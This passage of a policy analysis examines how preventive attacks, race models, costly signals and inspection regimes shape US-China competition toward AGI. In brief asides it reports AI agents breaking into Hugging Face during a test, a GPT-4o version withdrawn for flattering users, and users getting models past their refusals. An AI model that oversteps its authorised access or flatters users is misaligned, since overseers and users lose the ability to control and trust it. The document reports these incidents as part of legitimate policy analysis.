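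James Fearon, in his chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, doubts that AGI would overcome a nuclear deterrent. He argues that an attacker could never test a disarming first strike or a perfect missile defense under real conditions. The defender could also use decoys, move its weapons at random, disconnect its command systems from outside networks, or find other ways to deliver a bomb. So even a state with a huge economic and conventional military lead could not safely invade a rival with nuclear weapons. Fearon worries more that AGI will help individuals and small groups build weapons of mass destruction or undermine societies.

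If Fearon is right, a rival's breakthrough is less dangerous than many people fear, so L is lower. Nuclear weapons also raise K. Suppose an attack on American data centers would itself do Beijing 20 units of harm and carry a 5 percent chance of a nuclear war that would do 1,000. The risk of nuclear war adds 50, so K becomes 70. With L still at 100, Beijing would attack only if it thought a breakthrough was at least 70 percent likely. If L were only 60, even certainty of a breakthrough would not justify an attack.

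Karl Mueller warns in the same collection that a leader who believes a rival will soon be capable of a disarming first strike could attack to prevent it, even if such a strike is impossible. In the last example, a Chinese leader who expected an American breakthrough to be as bad as nuclear war would put L at 1,000, which would lower the threshold from 70 percent to 7 percent even though American AI had not changed. Fearon's argument therefore protects a country only if its rival's leaders believe it.

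### Protection that alarms the rival

Mueller groups the ways to avert a preventive attack into defense, threats of retaliation and reassurance. In the formula, defense lowers s, the chance that an attack works, threats of retaliation raise K, and reassurance can lower L. All three raise the attacker's threshold. But threats of retaliation work poorly against sabotage that the attacker can deny. If Washington couldn't prove who had ruined a training run, Beijing might expect to escape punishment, and K would be close to the cost of the hacking.

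Hiding a facility can help protect it, but it can also provoke an attack. China might, for example, be willing to attack if it put the probability that an American breakthrough was close above 0.2. If the United States hides its most important data center so well that an attack has only a 50 percent chance of stopping the project, that threshold rises to 0.4. But if China hears that the United States is hiding something, it may conclude that a breakthrough is close. If its estimate then rises from 0.1 to 0.5, it exceeds even the higher threshold, and China attacks. Hendrycks and colleagues expect hardened facilities, and even rumors of them, to alarm rivals in this way.

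Protection also takes time to build. If Beijing can destroy a data center this year but not once it is under a mountain, Beijing has a reason to attack before construction finishes, even if its evidence of a breakthrough is still poor.

Hendrycks and colleagues prefer to keep AI projects vulnerable so that the threat of sabotage remains credible. Delaney explains that someone who wants MAIM to work might even oppose the highest level of security for American laboratories. With weaker security, Chinese spies could check that nothing alarming was happening, and Beijing could stop a project by hacking instead of bombing. Someone who would rather the United States race should want hardened data centers and training runs spread over many sites. It seems unlikely that any American government would deliberately leave its most valuable technology open to Chinese hackers, who could steal it as well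 as watch it.

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends resilience instead. It proposes that the United States make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways of countering a rival's new AI-enabled weapons. The strategy aims neither to win the race nor to slow it down. It draws on how the superpowers stabilized the Cold War by putting missiles in hardened silos and submarines, so that neither could hope to win by striking first.

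Frelinger and Mueller's rideout approach could make both sides less likely to attack. A more resilient American AI industry gives Beijing less reason to attack it. If Washington can counter whatever China's AI makes possible, a Chinese breakthrough threatens it less, so it also has less reason to attack. But Beijing can't easily tell whether the American industry is merely resilient or is preparing to race ahead while protected from attack. A protected data center can go on making American AI more powerful, whereas missile submarines mostly protected a deterrent that already existed. The approach therefore works best if Beijing also has ways to counter American AI, which some in Washington would regard as a failure.

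### The Breakwater game

RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) introduces Breakwater, a game for exploring when competitors in an AI race would use cyberattacks or military force to slow each other down. The game is also meant to show how beliefs about the speed and direction of AI progress affect the risks that players take, and what makes the competition more or less stable.

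These are the right beliefs to study, because a player who expects AGI next year has much less time to wait for better evidence than one who expects it in twenty years. RAND describes its lessons from the early plays as initial observations and hypotheses. A useful next step would be to give several groups the same evidence about a rival but different beliefs about when AGI will arrive, and compare how often they attack. Players may still be quicker to attack than real leaders, because they don't have to live with the retaliation.

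## Whether better information makes a race safer

Accurate information about a rival can make a race between governments safer, but it can also make the race more dangerous. It would have helped in some of the earlier examples. Washington and Beijing raced because each wrongly thought the other careless, and better detection of secret projects could have prevented mistaken attacks. Someone who decides alone can't expect to lose by learning more, since they can always ignore what they learn. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) notes Thomas Schelling's 1960 observation that this doesn't hold between rivals. One rival may act differently because of what the other knows, and the change may hurt them both.

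### A race in which safety costs speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modeled a race to build the first powerful AI. The paper appeared in a journal in 2016. Its competing teams could be companies or states, and the race works like this:

1. Each team has a capability, c, which is equally likely to be anything between 0 and µ.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
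3. The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. A team can therefore make up for a lack of skill by taking fewer precautions.
4. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if another team's AI works, and 0 if any team causes a disaster. Enmity, e, ranges from 0, where a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The parameter µ measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners.

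Armstrong and colleagues find the Nash equilibrium under three conditions. With two teams, the reasoning is as follows.

If neither team knows any capabilities, even its own, both choose the same safety level, s, and each wins half the time. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning is worth s × e more than losing. But the cut also makes a disaster more likely in the half of cases the team would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/2. These effects balance when s = µ/(2e). If µ/(2e) is more than 1, both teams choose complete safety.

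If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses s = c/(1 + e), up to a maximum of 1. A strong team takes fewer risks because it expects to win and doesn't want to spoil its victory, while a weak team has to take more to have a chance of winning.

If both capabilities are public, the outcome depends on the gap between them, Δ. To overtake a leader with safety s, the laggard would have to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, so winning would be worth about s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s to it. The laggard therefore prefers to lose as long as s is no more than Δ/e. The leader chooses a safety level of Δ/e, or complete safety if Δ is larger than e.

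These are the resulting chances of disaster:

| Enmity and importance of skill | Nobody knows anything | Each knows its own capability | Both capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| e = 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| e = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Total ignorance is the safest condition because a team that doesn't know its own strength can't tell whether it needs to gamble. It is hard to imagine a government today being that ignorant. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers in 2013 nearly were, since they knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build. For states that can test their own models, the useful comparison is between the last two columns.

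Take the middle row, where publicity raises the risk from 33 to 42 percent, and consider three possible pairs of teams:

| Capabilities of the two teams | Risk if each knows only its own | Risk if both are public |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 and 1.4 | 25% | 90% |
| 1.5 and 0.3 | 25% | 0% |
| 0.3 and 0.2 | 85% | 90% |

When capabilities are private, the danger comes from pairs in which both teams are weak, whereas when they are public, any close race is dangerous, however skilled the teams. In this row, making capabilities public makes the race safer whenever the laggard has less than half the leader's capability, which is true of half of all pairs. It still increases the danger on average, because a leader who is ahead by 1 already takes every precaution, and a lead of 1.5 adds no further safety.

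Armstrong and colleagues write in their abstract that danger increases with how much the teams know about each other. The bottom row of the first table is an exception, which they discuss later in the paper. With an enmity of 0.5, the laggard gets something from the leader's success, so a smaller lead is enough to let the leader be careful, and publicity lowers the risk from 56 percent to 42 percent.

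### Correcting a false belief

Armstrong and colleagues compare knowledge only with ignorance, but their model can also show what happens when teams with a false belief learn the truth. Suppose e is still 1 and µ is still 2, and the teams' real capabilities are 1.5 and 0.3, but both believe the laggard is at 1.4. The leader thinks it is only 0.1 ahead, so it chooses a safety level of 0.1, and the chance of disaster is 90 percent. If both teams learn the truth, the risk falls to zero. An American government that took DeepSeek's R1 as proof that China had caught up could have made the same mistake as this leader.

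Now suppose the leader's real capability is 1.5 and its rival's is 1.4, but the leader believes the rival's is 0.3, and the rival knows about the mistake. The leader takes every precaution and scores 0.5. The rival can win with a safety level of just under 0.9, so the chance of disaster is slightly over 10 percent. If the leader's mistake is revealed and both teams know each other's real capabilities, the risk rises to 90 percent.

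### When luck matters

In this model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. A state with score k₁ beats a state with score k₂ with probability

exp(mk₁) / (exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂))

where m is the decisiveness of the race. A state whose score is 0.2 higher than its rival's wins 55 percent of the time if m is 1, 73 percent if m is 5 and 88 percent if m is 10. As m grows without limit, the model turns into the one in *Racing to the Precipice*.

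Luck makes cutting safety less attractive, because a state that does so for a higher score may lose anyway. If two equally capable states know they are equal, the model implies that each chooses a safety of 2/(m × e), up to a maximum of 1. The next table compares them with a pair in which the leader's capability is higher by 1, with enmity at 0.9 in both cases. The figures follow from the model's equations but do not appear in the article.

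| Decisiveness | Risk of disaster, equal states | Risk of disaster, leader ahead by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| m = 2 | 0% | 5% |
| m = 5 | 56% | 10% |
| m = 10 | 78% | 9% |

In the lopsided race, most or all of the danger comes from the state that is behind, which cuts corners on safety and sometimes wins by luck. In the close race, both states cut corners, and they cut far more when a small advantage is likely to decide who wins.

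Revealing capabilities can therefore lower the risk, because states that discover they are far apart compete less, or raise it, because states that discover they are close may drop their precautions. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the harm outweighs the benefit only in decisive races. With enmity at 0.9 and µ at 1.44, public capabilities are more dangerous than private ones when m is above about 6 and safer when m is below that. Even in a decisive race, the difference can be small. With the same enmity and µ but no luck, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give a risk of about 49 percent whether capabilities are public or private.

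Both papers find that states are at least as safe when they don't know their own capabilities, that enmity adds to the danger, and that a close race in public view is dangerous. They differ on how often openness does harm, mainly because one assumes that the best-placed team always wins. Whether that assumption is realistic for AI depends on the technology. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be high when a new technology improves on an existing one, and low when researchers are still searching for an approach that works. If AGI mostly requires more compute and known methods, the race is probably decisive. If it requires an idea nobody has had yet, luck will matter more and openness should be safer.

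Both governments also have to agree about this. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that a state might cut corners because it thinks its rival believes the race is decisive, even if it doesn't believe that itself. They warn that hype about rapid and certain progress could have the same effect.

Lopsided races are not safer in every model. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, earlier work on the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed* found that a larger gap between leader and laggard lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high. A laggard that hates the leader enough may use a dangerous technology early because it has no other way to win. Enmity between Washington and Beijing may be this high if each thinks the other would use superintelligence to dominate it.

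### Four races from the past

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their model with four historical cases:

| Case | What states knew | Gap with the leader | Risk taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| American and Soviet missiles, 1950s | Private | Large | High |
| The space race | Public | Small | High |
| States that joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Public | Large | Low |
| South Africa's nuclear weapons | Private | Small | Low |

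They argue that the Soviet Union might have prevented the American missile buildup by credibly revealing how few missiles it had. But their own figures cast doubt on this. The United States had 40 missiles in 1961, when it learned that the missile gap didn't exist, and over 1,000 by 1965. Learning this didn't stop a program that was already under way. South Africa secretly assembled its first nuclear weapon in 1979 and nobody raced against it, but it had no obvious close competitor.

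The cases also mostly show how fast states built weapons, not how many precautions they skipped. The atomic bomb better shows how decisiveness affects safety. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists were still publishing their results. As the estimates narrowed, the United States spent far more on the bomb. It went ahead with the first test in 1945 although the physicist Edward Teller still worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. But the United States had also entered the war in the meantime, which would have made its government less cautious regardless of the estimates.

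### Seeing whether a rival has slowed down

The models above treat a race as a single decision. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, slower than the firms' top speed. Whenever the best AI is ahead of safety research, there is a chance of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. The firms can race or both keep pace with safety research.

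Restraint can last in this model if each firm would start racing in response to the other doing so. But a firm can respond only to what it sees, and Fudenberg and Koh assume that a rival's new capability becomes visible after a fixed delay, similar to the disclosure lag. A firm that starts racing can then build a lead before its rival reacts.

How much delay the firms can tolerate depends on the risk of disaster. Suppose that developing at full speed raises a firm's profits by 20 percent a year and cuts its rival's by 10 percent, that safety research moves at half that speed, and that firms discount future profits by 30 percent a year. If the risk of disaster from running ahead of safety research is below 5 percent a year, restraint fails however short the delay. At 6 percent, the firms can sustain restraint if the delay is at most about ten months, and at 7.5 percent, if it is at most about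 two years and eight months. Above 10 percent, the risk of disaster alone deters the firms from running ahead, so the delay doesn't matter.

In *Racing to the Precipice*, a team uses knowledge of its rival's progress to judge how much safety it must give up to win, whereas in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a firm uses it to check that its rival is still holding back. The same test scores could therefore make an uncontrolled race more dangerous but help an agreement survive. Openness doesn't guarantee an agreement, however, because mutual racing remains an equilibrium at every delay. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), an earlier paper by the same two economists, firms can't restart once they stop. If the risk is high and they can't monitor each other well, each may keep going in the hope that the other will stop first.

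Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the delay by letting an outside evaluator track their internal research. One weakness of their model is its assumption that a hidden system can't do harm until its developer deploys it. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, so real systems can be dangerous before deployment.

### Whether a faster race would be steadier

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage disagree about whether speed is part of the problem. Kreps worries most about the uncertain period before AGI, which she compares to 1945–1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She expects full AGI in 15 to 30 years, and argues that reaching it faster and more openly could shorten the dangerous period. AGI might then help governments forecast how a rival would react to a blockade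 or sanctions.

Kreps assumes that governments can see test results, the size of training runs and other signs of progress, and most of the benefit in her argument comes from this openness. She concedes that a state could end up at a disadvantage if it opens up while its rival stays secretive. To make her case, she would have to show that a faster race would also be more open, though companies in a hurry have good reason to be secretive. She would also have to show that the arrival of AGI would end the uncertainty, but governments may not agree on when it has arrived.

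A shorter period of ambiguity may not be safer if each month of it is more dangerous. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance of a serious miscalculation each month. The chance of at least one is about 70 percent over ten years and 45 percent over five. But if faster AI progress doubles the monthly chance to 2 percent, the chance over five years is also about 70 percent. Faster progress could raise the monthly chance because a six-month disclosure lag hides more when AI is improving faster.

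Brundage thinks competition already makes companies less careful about safety. In 2025 he observed that leading companies were giving outside testers a few days to a few weeks, but two years earlier they had sometimes held models back for many months. He adds that the policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all allowed them to relax safeguards if competitors did. He expected computers to do almost every economically valuable task done on a computer better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027, which would leave little time to prepare. One crisis he fears is a "flash war", in which automated military systems provoke each other faster than people can intervene.

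Shorter testing could also mean that companies have become better at testing. Brundage replies that they still release models with problems they could have found, such as a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew because it flattered users. This is reasonable evidence of haste but doesn't show that haste causes catastrophes. Brundage would have to show that companies skip more precautions when a competitor is close, and that those precautions would have prevented serious harm. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after it failed internal tests, despite being in a close race, which is some evidence against him.

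He would also have to separate speed from rivalry. In *Racing to the Precipice*, teams give up safety to beat each other, and a team with no rival would have no reason to, however fast its research went. Slowing everyone down might not help much if the companies remained as close together and as eager to win. Slowing down would help if safety research caught up in the extra time, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

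### What the information is about

Governments could share several kinds of information about AI, and the effects would differ.

Armstrong and Emery-Xu and their colleagues study information about relative position. This information tends to make a race safer when one side is well ahead or luck matters a lot, and more dangerous when two states are almost level near the end of a decisive race. A state may also be unable to keep its position private. If a laboratory publishes its test scores whenever they are impressive, rivals will take silence as a sign of weakness. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* contains a similar example, in which an AI that can reveal what it knows can't credibly promise to stay silent.

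Information about the dangers of AI can help in a different way, because a disaster would harm both states. As in the RAND model, evidence that raises both governments' estimates of the shared danger can make restraint possible, as long as each knows that the other accepts the evidence. Evidence that AI is safer than governments feared would make restraint harder to achieve, but also less important. Some evidence of danger also shows rivals what is possible. For example, a detailed report that a new model can find thousands of software vulnerabilities would reveal that such a model can be built.

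Information about intentions affects enmity, e, which falls if two equally matched governments learn that neither would use a victory to dominate the other. With µ at 1 and public capabilities, lowering e from 1 to 0.5 cuts the risk of disaster from 67 to 42 percent. But revealing intentions can also make a rival more willing to take risks. In Patell and Guest's model, this happens when a state that alone knows its intentions reveals that it would use a decisive strategic advantage to violate its rival's sovereignty.

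Technical methods are the most obvious example of information that can speed up a race when shared. In the example with capabilities of 1.5 and 0.3, the leader could take full precautions and still stay ahead. If it published a training method that raised the laggard to 1.2, the gap would shrink to 0.3, and the risk would go from zero to 70 percent when enmity is 1. Methods that only make AI safer should help, because they let a state take more precautions without losing as much ground. Fudenberg and Koh find that faster progress in safety makes restraint easier to sustain. But many methods improve both safety and capability. A technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably can prevent accidents and also make the model more useful to an army.

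A leader might still share useful methods as part of a bargain. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) analyzes a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards of being ahead are large, the pact can prevent a race only if the gap between the two is neither too big nor too small. A laggard that has almost caught up probably has little to gain from the leader's help and a good chance of winning without it.

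### How the theories could be tested

All the percentages in these models come from assumptions. Nobody has measured enmity or decisiveness in a real AI race, and no experiment has shown that governments take fewer precautions when they learn that a rival is close.

Experiments could test part of the theory. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a game in which two companies choose each round between a safe move, which advances them by 1, and an unsafe move, which advances them by 1.5 but adds to the risk of a setback if they win. The race lasts at least five rounds and then has a 20 percent chance of ending after each one. A researcher could show some players their rival's progress, hide it from others, and vary how much luck affects the result. If Emery-Xu and colleagues are right, players who can see that they are level should choose more unsafe moves than players who can't see their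 rival's progress, and the difference should shrink when luck matters more. The researcher would need to add a disaster that hurts both players, because the game's setback affects only the winner. The players should also be people, since the study found that people's strategies varied more than those of leading language models.

Company records would give more direct evidence of how laboratories make decisions. A regulator could compare how long laboratories tested each AI model before release with how far ahead they believed they were at the time. It would need their internal estimates, because a company that wrongly thinks a competitor is about to overtake it will act as if that were true. If a laboratory tests for less time when its estimated lead shrinks, and the AI models it then releases cause more accidents, that would support both Brundage and the race models. To test Kreps's claim,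 the regulator could check whether laboratories in faster-moving fields disclose more or less about their unreleased models.

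## Signals, inspection and talks as remedies for misperception

A government that wants to correct its rival's false beliefs first has to get the rival to believe it. Washington would deny having plans to dominate China whether or not the denial were true, so Beijing learns little from hearing it. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, cheap talk can sometimes help, but not when a state would gain a great deal from being the only one to arm. A government can instead make a sacrifice to show that it is sincere, let its rival inspect it, or build up regular contact in which the two sides can question each other.

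### Four ways to pay for credibility

A costly signal is an act that reveals an actor's intentions to a rival because an actor with other intentions would lose too much by doing it. Patell and Guest ask which signals could convince China that the United States would not threaten its survival, even if American AI made such a threat easy. They call this policy "restraint" and distinguish four kinds of signal by when the United States bears the loss and whether its later behavior affects how much it loses.

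| Signal | When Washington pays | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks its word | The president publicly promises never to use AI against another country's sovereignty |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Washington spends heavily on research into making AI obey rules about sovereignty |
| Installment cost | Later, whatever it does | Washington commits to paying a permanent staff to audit military AI |
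| Reducible cost | Now, but it recovers the cost by keeping its word | Washington places valuable assets with a third country, which keeps them if Washington turns aggressive |

Their model of the promise works like this, with Washington and Beijing as the players:

1. Washington is either restrained or aggressive, and only Washington knows which. It chooses whether to make a promise that would cost it m to break.
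2. Beijing decides whether to attack. An attack costs each side K.
3. If Beijing doesn't attack, Washington gains a decisive strategic advantage and decides whether to use it. Using it costs Beijing L, which is more than K. It is worth V to an aggressive Washington and nothing to a restrained one. If Washington doesn't use it, both sides get 0.

Suppose, for illustration, that K is 20, L is 100 and V is 50. If breaking the promise loses Washington at least 50, even an aggressive government there has no reason to break it. Beijing can then safely leave Washington alone, although it still doesn't know which kind of government it faces. Game theorists call this a pooling equilibrium, because both kinds of government behave the same way.

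The basic game has no separating equilibrium, in which only a restrained Washington would make the promise and Beijing could tell which type it faced. An aggressive Washington that stayed silent would suffer an attack and lose 20. If it made the promise, it would avoid the attack and get at least 0, so it would make the promise too.

Patell and Guest get a separating equilibrium only by adding a loss, r, that an aggressive Washington suffers if it leaves its advantage unused, perhaps because it expects China to catch up. The equilibrium then requires m to be at least V + K and r to be at least K. In the example, Washington must lose at least 70 by breaking the promise and at least 20 by leaving the advantage unused. An aggressive Washington would then rather suffer an attack now than make a promise it would regret either keeping or breaking, and few governments can be like that. In practice,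 a promise seems more likely to work by making aggression unprofitable than by revealing who is aggressive.

In this game, sunk costs cannot show that Washington is restrained and can even suggest that it is aggressive. A restrained government would accept a cost of up to 20 to avoid an attack. An aggressive one would accept up to 70, because it would avoid the attack and also gain 50 from dominance later. A cost between 20 and 70 would therefore deter only the restrained government, and a higher one would deter both. Installment costs fail for the same reason.

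Like a promise, a reducible cost can work if Washington would lose more than it gained by turning aggressive. Its advantage is that Washington would lose something tangible, whether or not anyone was outraged. Patell and Guest suggest keeping a large number of American AI chips in a country that Washington doesn't control. American companies could use the chips remotely, so they could stay there indefinitely, and the host could seize or destroy them if Washington broke its word. Washington might try to recapture the chips by force, but it would have to do that while attacking its rival.

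### Why signals lose their value

Patell and Guest identify two problems that the prospect of a decisive strategic advantage makes worse. In what they call the power shift problem, a cost that looks enormous today may be trivial to a country that AI has made far richer and stronger. Other countries could then do little to punish it. American voters also might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the United States benefited.

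The type shift problem is that a restrained government may become aggressive as dominance comes within reach, or when new people take office. When the penalty for breaking the promise is too small to stop an aggressive successor, Beijing should hold off only if it puts the chance of such a successor at K/L or less, which in the example is 20 percent, the same as its action threshold. Patell and Guest think a type shift can undo even the pooling equilibrium. Their claim seems too strong, since a penalty large enough to bind an aggressive government today would also bind an equally aggressive one later. But the promise would fail if the successor valued dominance more than anyone had expected.

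A signal can also alarm the rival it is meant to reassure. The Pentagon protects its most sensitive weapons projects through Special Access Programs. If Washington promised Congress fuller reports on any such program that used AI, Beijing might conclude that the United States was about to have new AI weapons. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, adds that a country's reputation changes slowly. Foreign audiences can almost always find some action or remark that confirms what they already suspected.

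### Putting aggression out of reach

A more ambitious approach is what Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee, which makes aggression very difficult or impossible instead of less attractive. The United States could build AI that lacked the most threatening capabilities, or that refused to use them even when American officials asked. China would then have to believe that every American system it knew about had these limits and that no others existed.

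Nobody can yet build such a guarantee. Users often get models to do things that their developers have forbidden, and anyone with a copy of a model's weights can cheaply remove its refusals. A model that refused to design weapons might still make discoveries that people could turn into weapons, or help build a successor without the same limits. A rule against building such a successor, like the one Delaney considered, would be dangerous if the limits it preserved turned out to be wrong.

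States could build limits into the weapons themselves. A weapon that could fire only after an enemy attack would be useless for a first strike, but it would need a way to detect an attack, and both sides would have reason to fool it. A missile that disabled itself on entering Chinese airspace would be harder to fool, because it would only need to determine its location. Patell and Guest concede that Washington is very unlikely to accept constraints like these today.

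### How a rival's uncertainty helps

Patell and Guest think restraint is more feasible than this suggests, because Beijing is probably uncertain. Beijing would attack out of fear only if it thought it likely enough that a decisive strategic advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, and that the United States will use it against China.

Suppose Beijing puts these probabilities at 50, 60 and 80 percent, each assuming that the earlier events happen. Its estimate of the danger is then 24 percent, above its 20 percent threshold for attacking. A signal that lowered the last probability from 80 to 60 percent would bring the estimate down to 18 percent, so Beijing wouldn't attack. If Beijing were certain that the United States would get a decisive strategic advantage, the same signal would lower the estimate only to 60 percent, and Beijing would still attack. The commitment also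 doesn't have to be permanent if Beijing expects to catch up.

This gives Washington a reason not to exaggerate what AGI could do. Mueller recommends that the leading country avoid overselling AGI's military potential, but he notes that the American government has little influence on how AGI is portrayed compared with companies trying to attract investors.

Costly signals mostly affect what a rival believes about a government's preferences. An aggressive government could exploit them by signaling just enough to keep its rival below the action threshold until its own advantage was secure. This would be especially likely to work against an uncertain rival, which would need less reassurance.

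### Sincere developers and imitators

Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, studies a similar problem among AI companies. Two companies can publish the same ethical principles when only one of them means it, and nobody can observe their intentions. Rosenstock recommends looking for signals that are hard to fake. Published principles are easier to fake, much as harmless frogs can copy the bright colors of poisonous ones. Giving an outside auditor real access is harder to fake, like the high leap a gazelle may make when it sees a predator, which is difficult for a gazelle that isn't fit enough to escape.

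A signal that is easy to fake can still be credible if sending it requires a sacrifice. Rosenstock describes an earlier model in which players of a repeated prisoner's dilemma can apologize after cheating. Cooperation can survive if apologies require a sacrifice or are hard to fake, but the players must play each other often, and some must be willing to risk trusting an apology. A state may not expect another round if it thinks one breakthrough will settle everything.

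Rosenstock also explains how deception can last. People keep trusting a signal if lies are rare or small, or if they can't verify it. A company can mislead without lying by publicizing only its good test scores. It can also pass its claims through universities or government bodies, which people may trust more. Once outsiders reward a particular sign of good behavior, companies work on the sign instead of the behavior. If Beijing took published safety policies as proof of American restraint, Washington could easily produce more of them. Rosenstock's sources suggest relying on a variety of indicators, which would be harder to fake together.

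### Ways to inspect AI training

Inspection addresses beliefs about capabilities. Most of the proposals for AI concern large training runs, and they draw on different kinds of evidence:

| Method | What it could establish | What it could miss | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registration | How much compute a country has, and who owns it | Unregistered chips, and what any chip is doing | Records are incomplete, especially on where chips are |
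| Data center inspection | Whether a declared site has the declared equipment | Undeclared sites, and past or future use | Needs little new technology, but states must grant access |
| Measurement on chips or networks | Whether chips took part in a large training run | Chips without the devices, and runs disguised as ordinary use | Much of the equipment still has to be built or tested |
| Staff interviews | What a project was for, and whether there are others | Anything staff don't know or are afraid to mention | Possible now, if staff can speak safely |

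A chip register would record each advanced chip when it left the factory and every later change of owner. Inspectors could visit randomly selected sites to check whether the chips were there. Koopmanschap and Barten reported that researchers can already trace most frontier AI chips to their owners but know the locations of only a small share.

An inspector in a data center can count the chips and check how they are connected, but can't see what they are computing. In 2023, Yonadav Shavit proposed having chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training. The developer would keep records of its training runs, and inspectors would check whether those records could account for the snapshots from a sample of chips. Large runs would be hard to hide. If a forbidden run used 10,000 of a country's 1 million registered chips, a random sample of 300 would have about a 95 percent chance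 of including at least one of those 10,000.

Measuring network traffic relies on chips having to exchange a lot of data when they train a model together. Inspectors could attach devices to the cables to measure or limit this traffic. The method suits pre-training best. Some kinds of post-training spend much of their time generating answers, which looks more like serving customers, and post-training takes a growing share of compute.

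*Verifying International Agreements on AI* found in 2025 that states could eventually combine six largely independent verification approaches, based on chips, attached devices and people. However, many of the technologies had not yet been built or stress-tested. In February 2026, Patell and Guest still described the technology as relatively nascent. They cited one type of tamper-resistant hardware for enforcing limits on AI chips, which its designers estimated might take "several years" to develop.

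Interviews need no new equipment, but witnesses have to feel safe. When United Nations inspectors returned to Iraq in 2002, they wanted to speak to weapons scientists in private, but many insisted on having an Iraqi official or a tape recorder in the room. The inspectors couldn't easily tell whether these scientists had something to hide or were afraid of their government.

A deceptive state could exploit inspection by opening its ordinary data centers and doing the forbidden work elsewhere. Its rival would find no violations at the declared sites and become more confident that there were none anywhere. Even an honest state would struggle to prove that it had no secret projects. Inspection also reveals little about preferences, since a state can obey every limit on training while planning to dominate its rival as soon as the limits expire.

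### When inspectors learn too much

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that an inspection can fail by revealing too little to show that a state is complying, or so much that its rival may be able to use the information to attack or gain an advantage.

Suppose an arms control agreement would save each of two countries 10 units, but would hold only if inspectors had at least a 60 percent chance of catching a violation. Both countries would gain from signing if inspections that thorough exposed secrets worth 6 to each, but neither would sign if the secrets were worth 15. In the second case, more limited inspections might expose secrets worth only 8, but if they caught just 30 percent of violations, neither country could trust the other to comply, and no version of the agreement would work even though both might want one.

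Iraq had some reason to worry about this. In January 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the United Nations inspections to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security services. American and British forces had bombed Iraq the month before.

Vaynman and Tristan Volpe apply the argument to AI in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. They think arms control is hardest when outsiders can't easily tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and when the technology is part of everything else a country does. Warships and fighter aircraft look different from civilian ships and planes. Civilian and military nuclear work can look alike, but it takes place in a few specialized facilities, and an inspector at a nuclear power plant learns little about a country's conventional forces.

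Vaynman and Volpe place AI in the "dead zone" for arms control for two reasons. The same software can guide a delivery drone or a weapon, so military uses are hard to tell from civilian ones. Inspectors might also need to see a country's algorithms, training data and plans for using AI, which could expose commercial secrets and military weaknesses. Vaynman and Volpe therefore reject proposals to copy the International Atomic Energy Agency for AI.

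Coe and Vaynman's argument is strongest for agreements about how states use AI. An agreement that only limited the size of training runs might not require inspectors to see any data or algorithms. A device that could report only whether a run had exceeded the limit would greatly reduce the conflict they describe. But the host would have to be sure that the device wasn't being used to spy, and the inspectors would have to be sure that the host hadn't tampered with it.

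### An AI cartel

Vaynman and Volpe propose making military AI easy to recognize through a cartel of leading states and companies that would set common standards for AI in weapons. Military systems might have to carry a digital watermark, run on separate hardware, or produce explanations of their decisions that auditors could follow. Members would make compliance a condition of sharing military AI with their allies.

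The history of rockets suggests that policy can create visible differences between military and civilian uses of a technology. In the 1960s, the superpowers deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in similar ways. By the 1970s, they had put missiles in hardened underground silos to protect them from attack. Civilian agencies kept their rockets above ground and designed them to carry heavy loads, so an observer could tell the two apart.

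Companies might join for commercial reasons. American chemical companies supported the treaty banning chemical weapons partly because being shut out of regulated markets could have cost them $600 million a year. Governments are also large customers for AI, and could refuse to buy military systems that didn't meet the standards.

The cartel's main weakness is that it works only if states gain little by cheating. Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that it requires any secret advantage to be brief and limited, and that the first state to reach AGI must not gain the power to eliminate its adversaries. Leaders who fear a decisive strategic advantage don't believe these conditions would hold. The cartel would therefore be easiest to form among governments that were not very afraid of each other.

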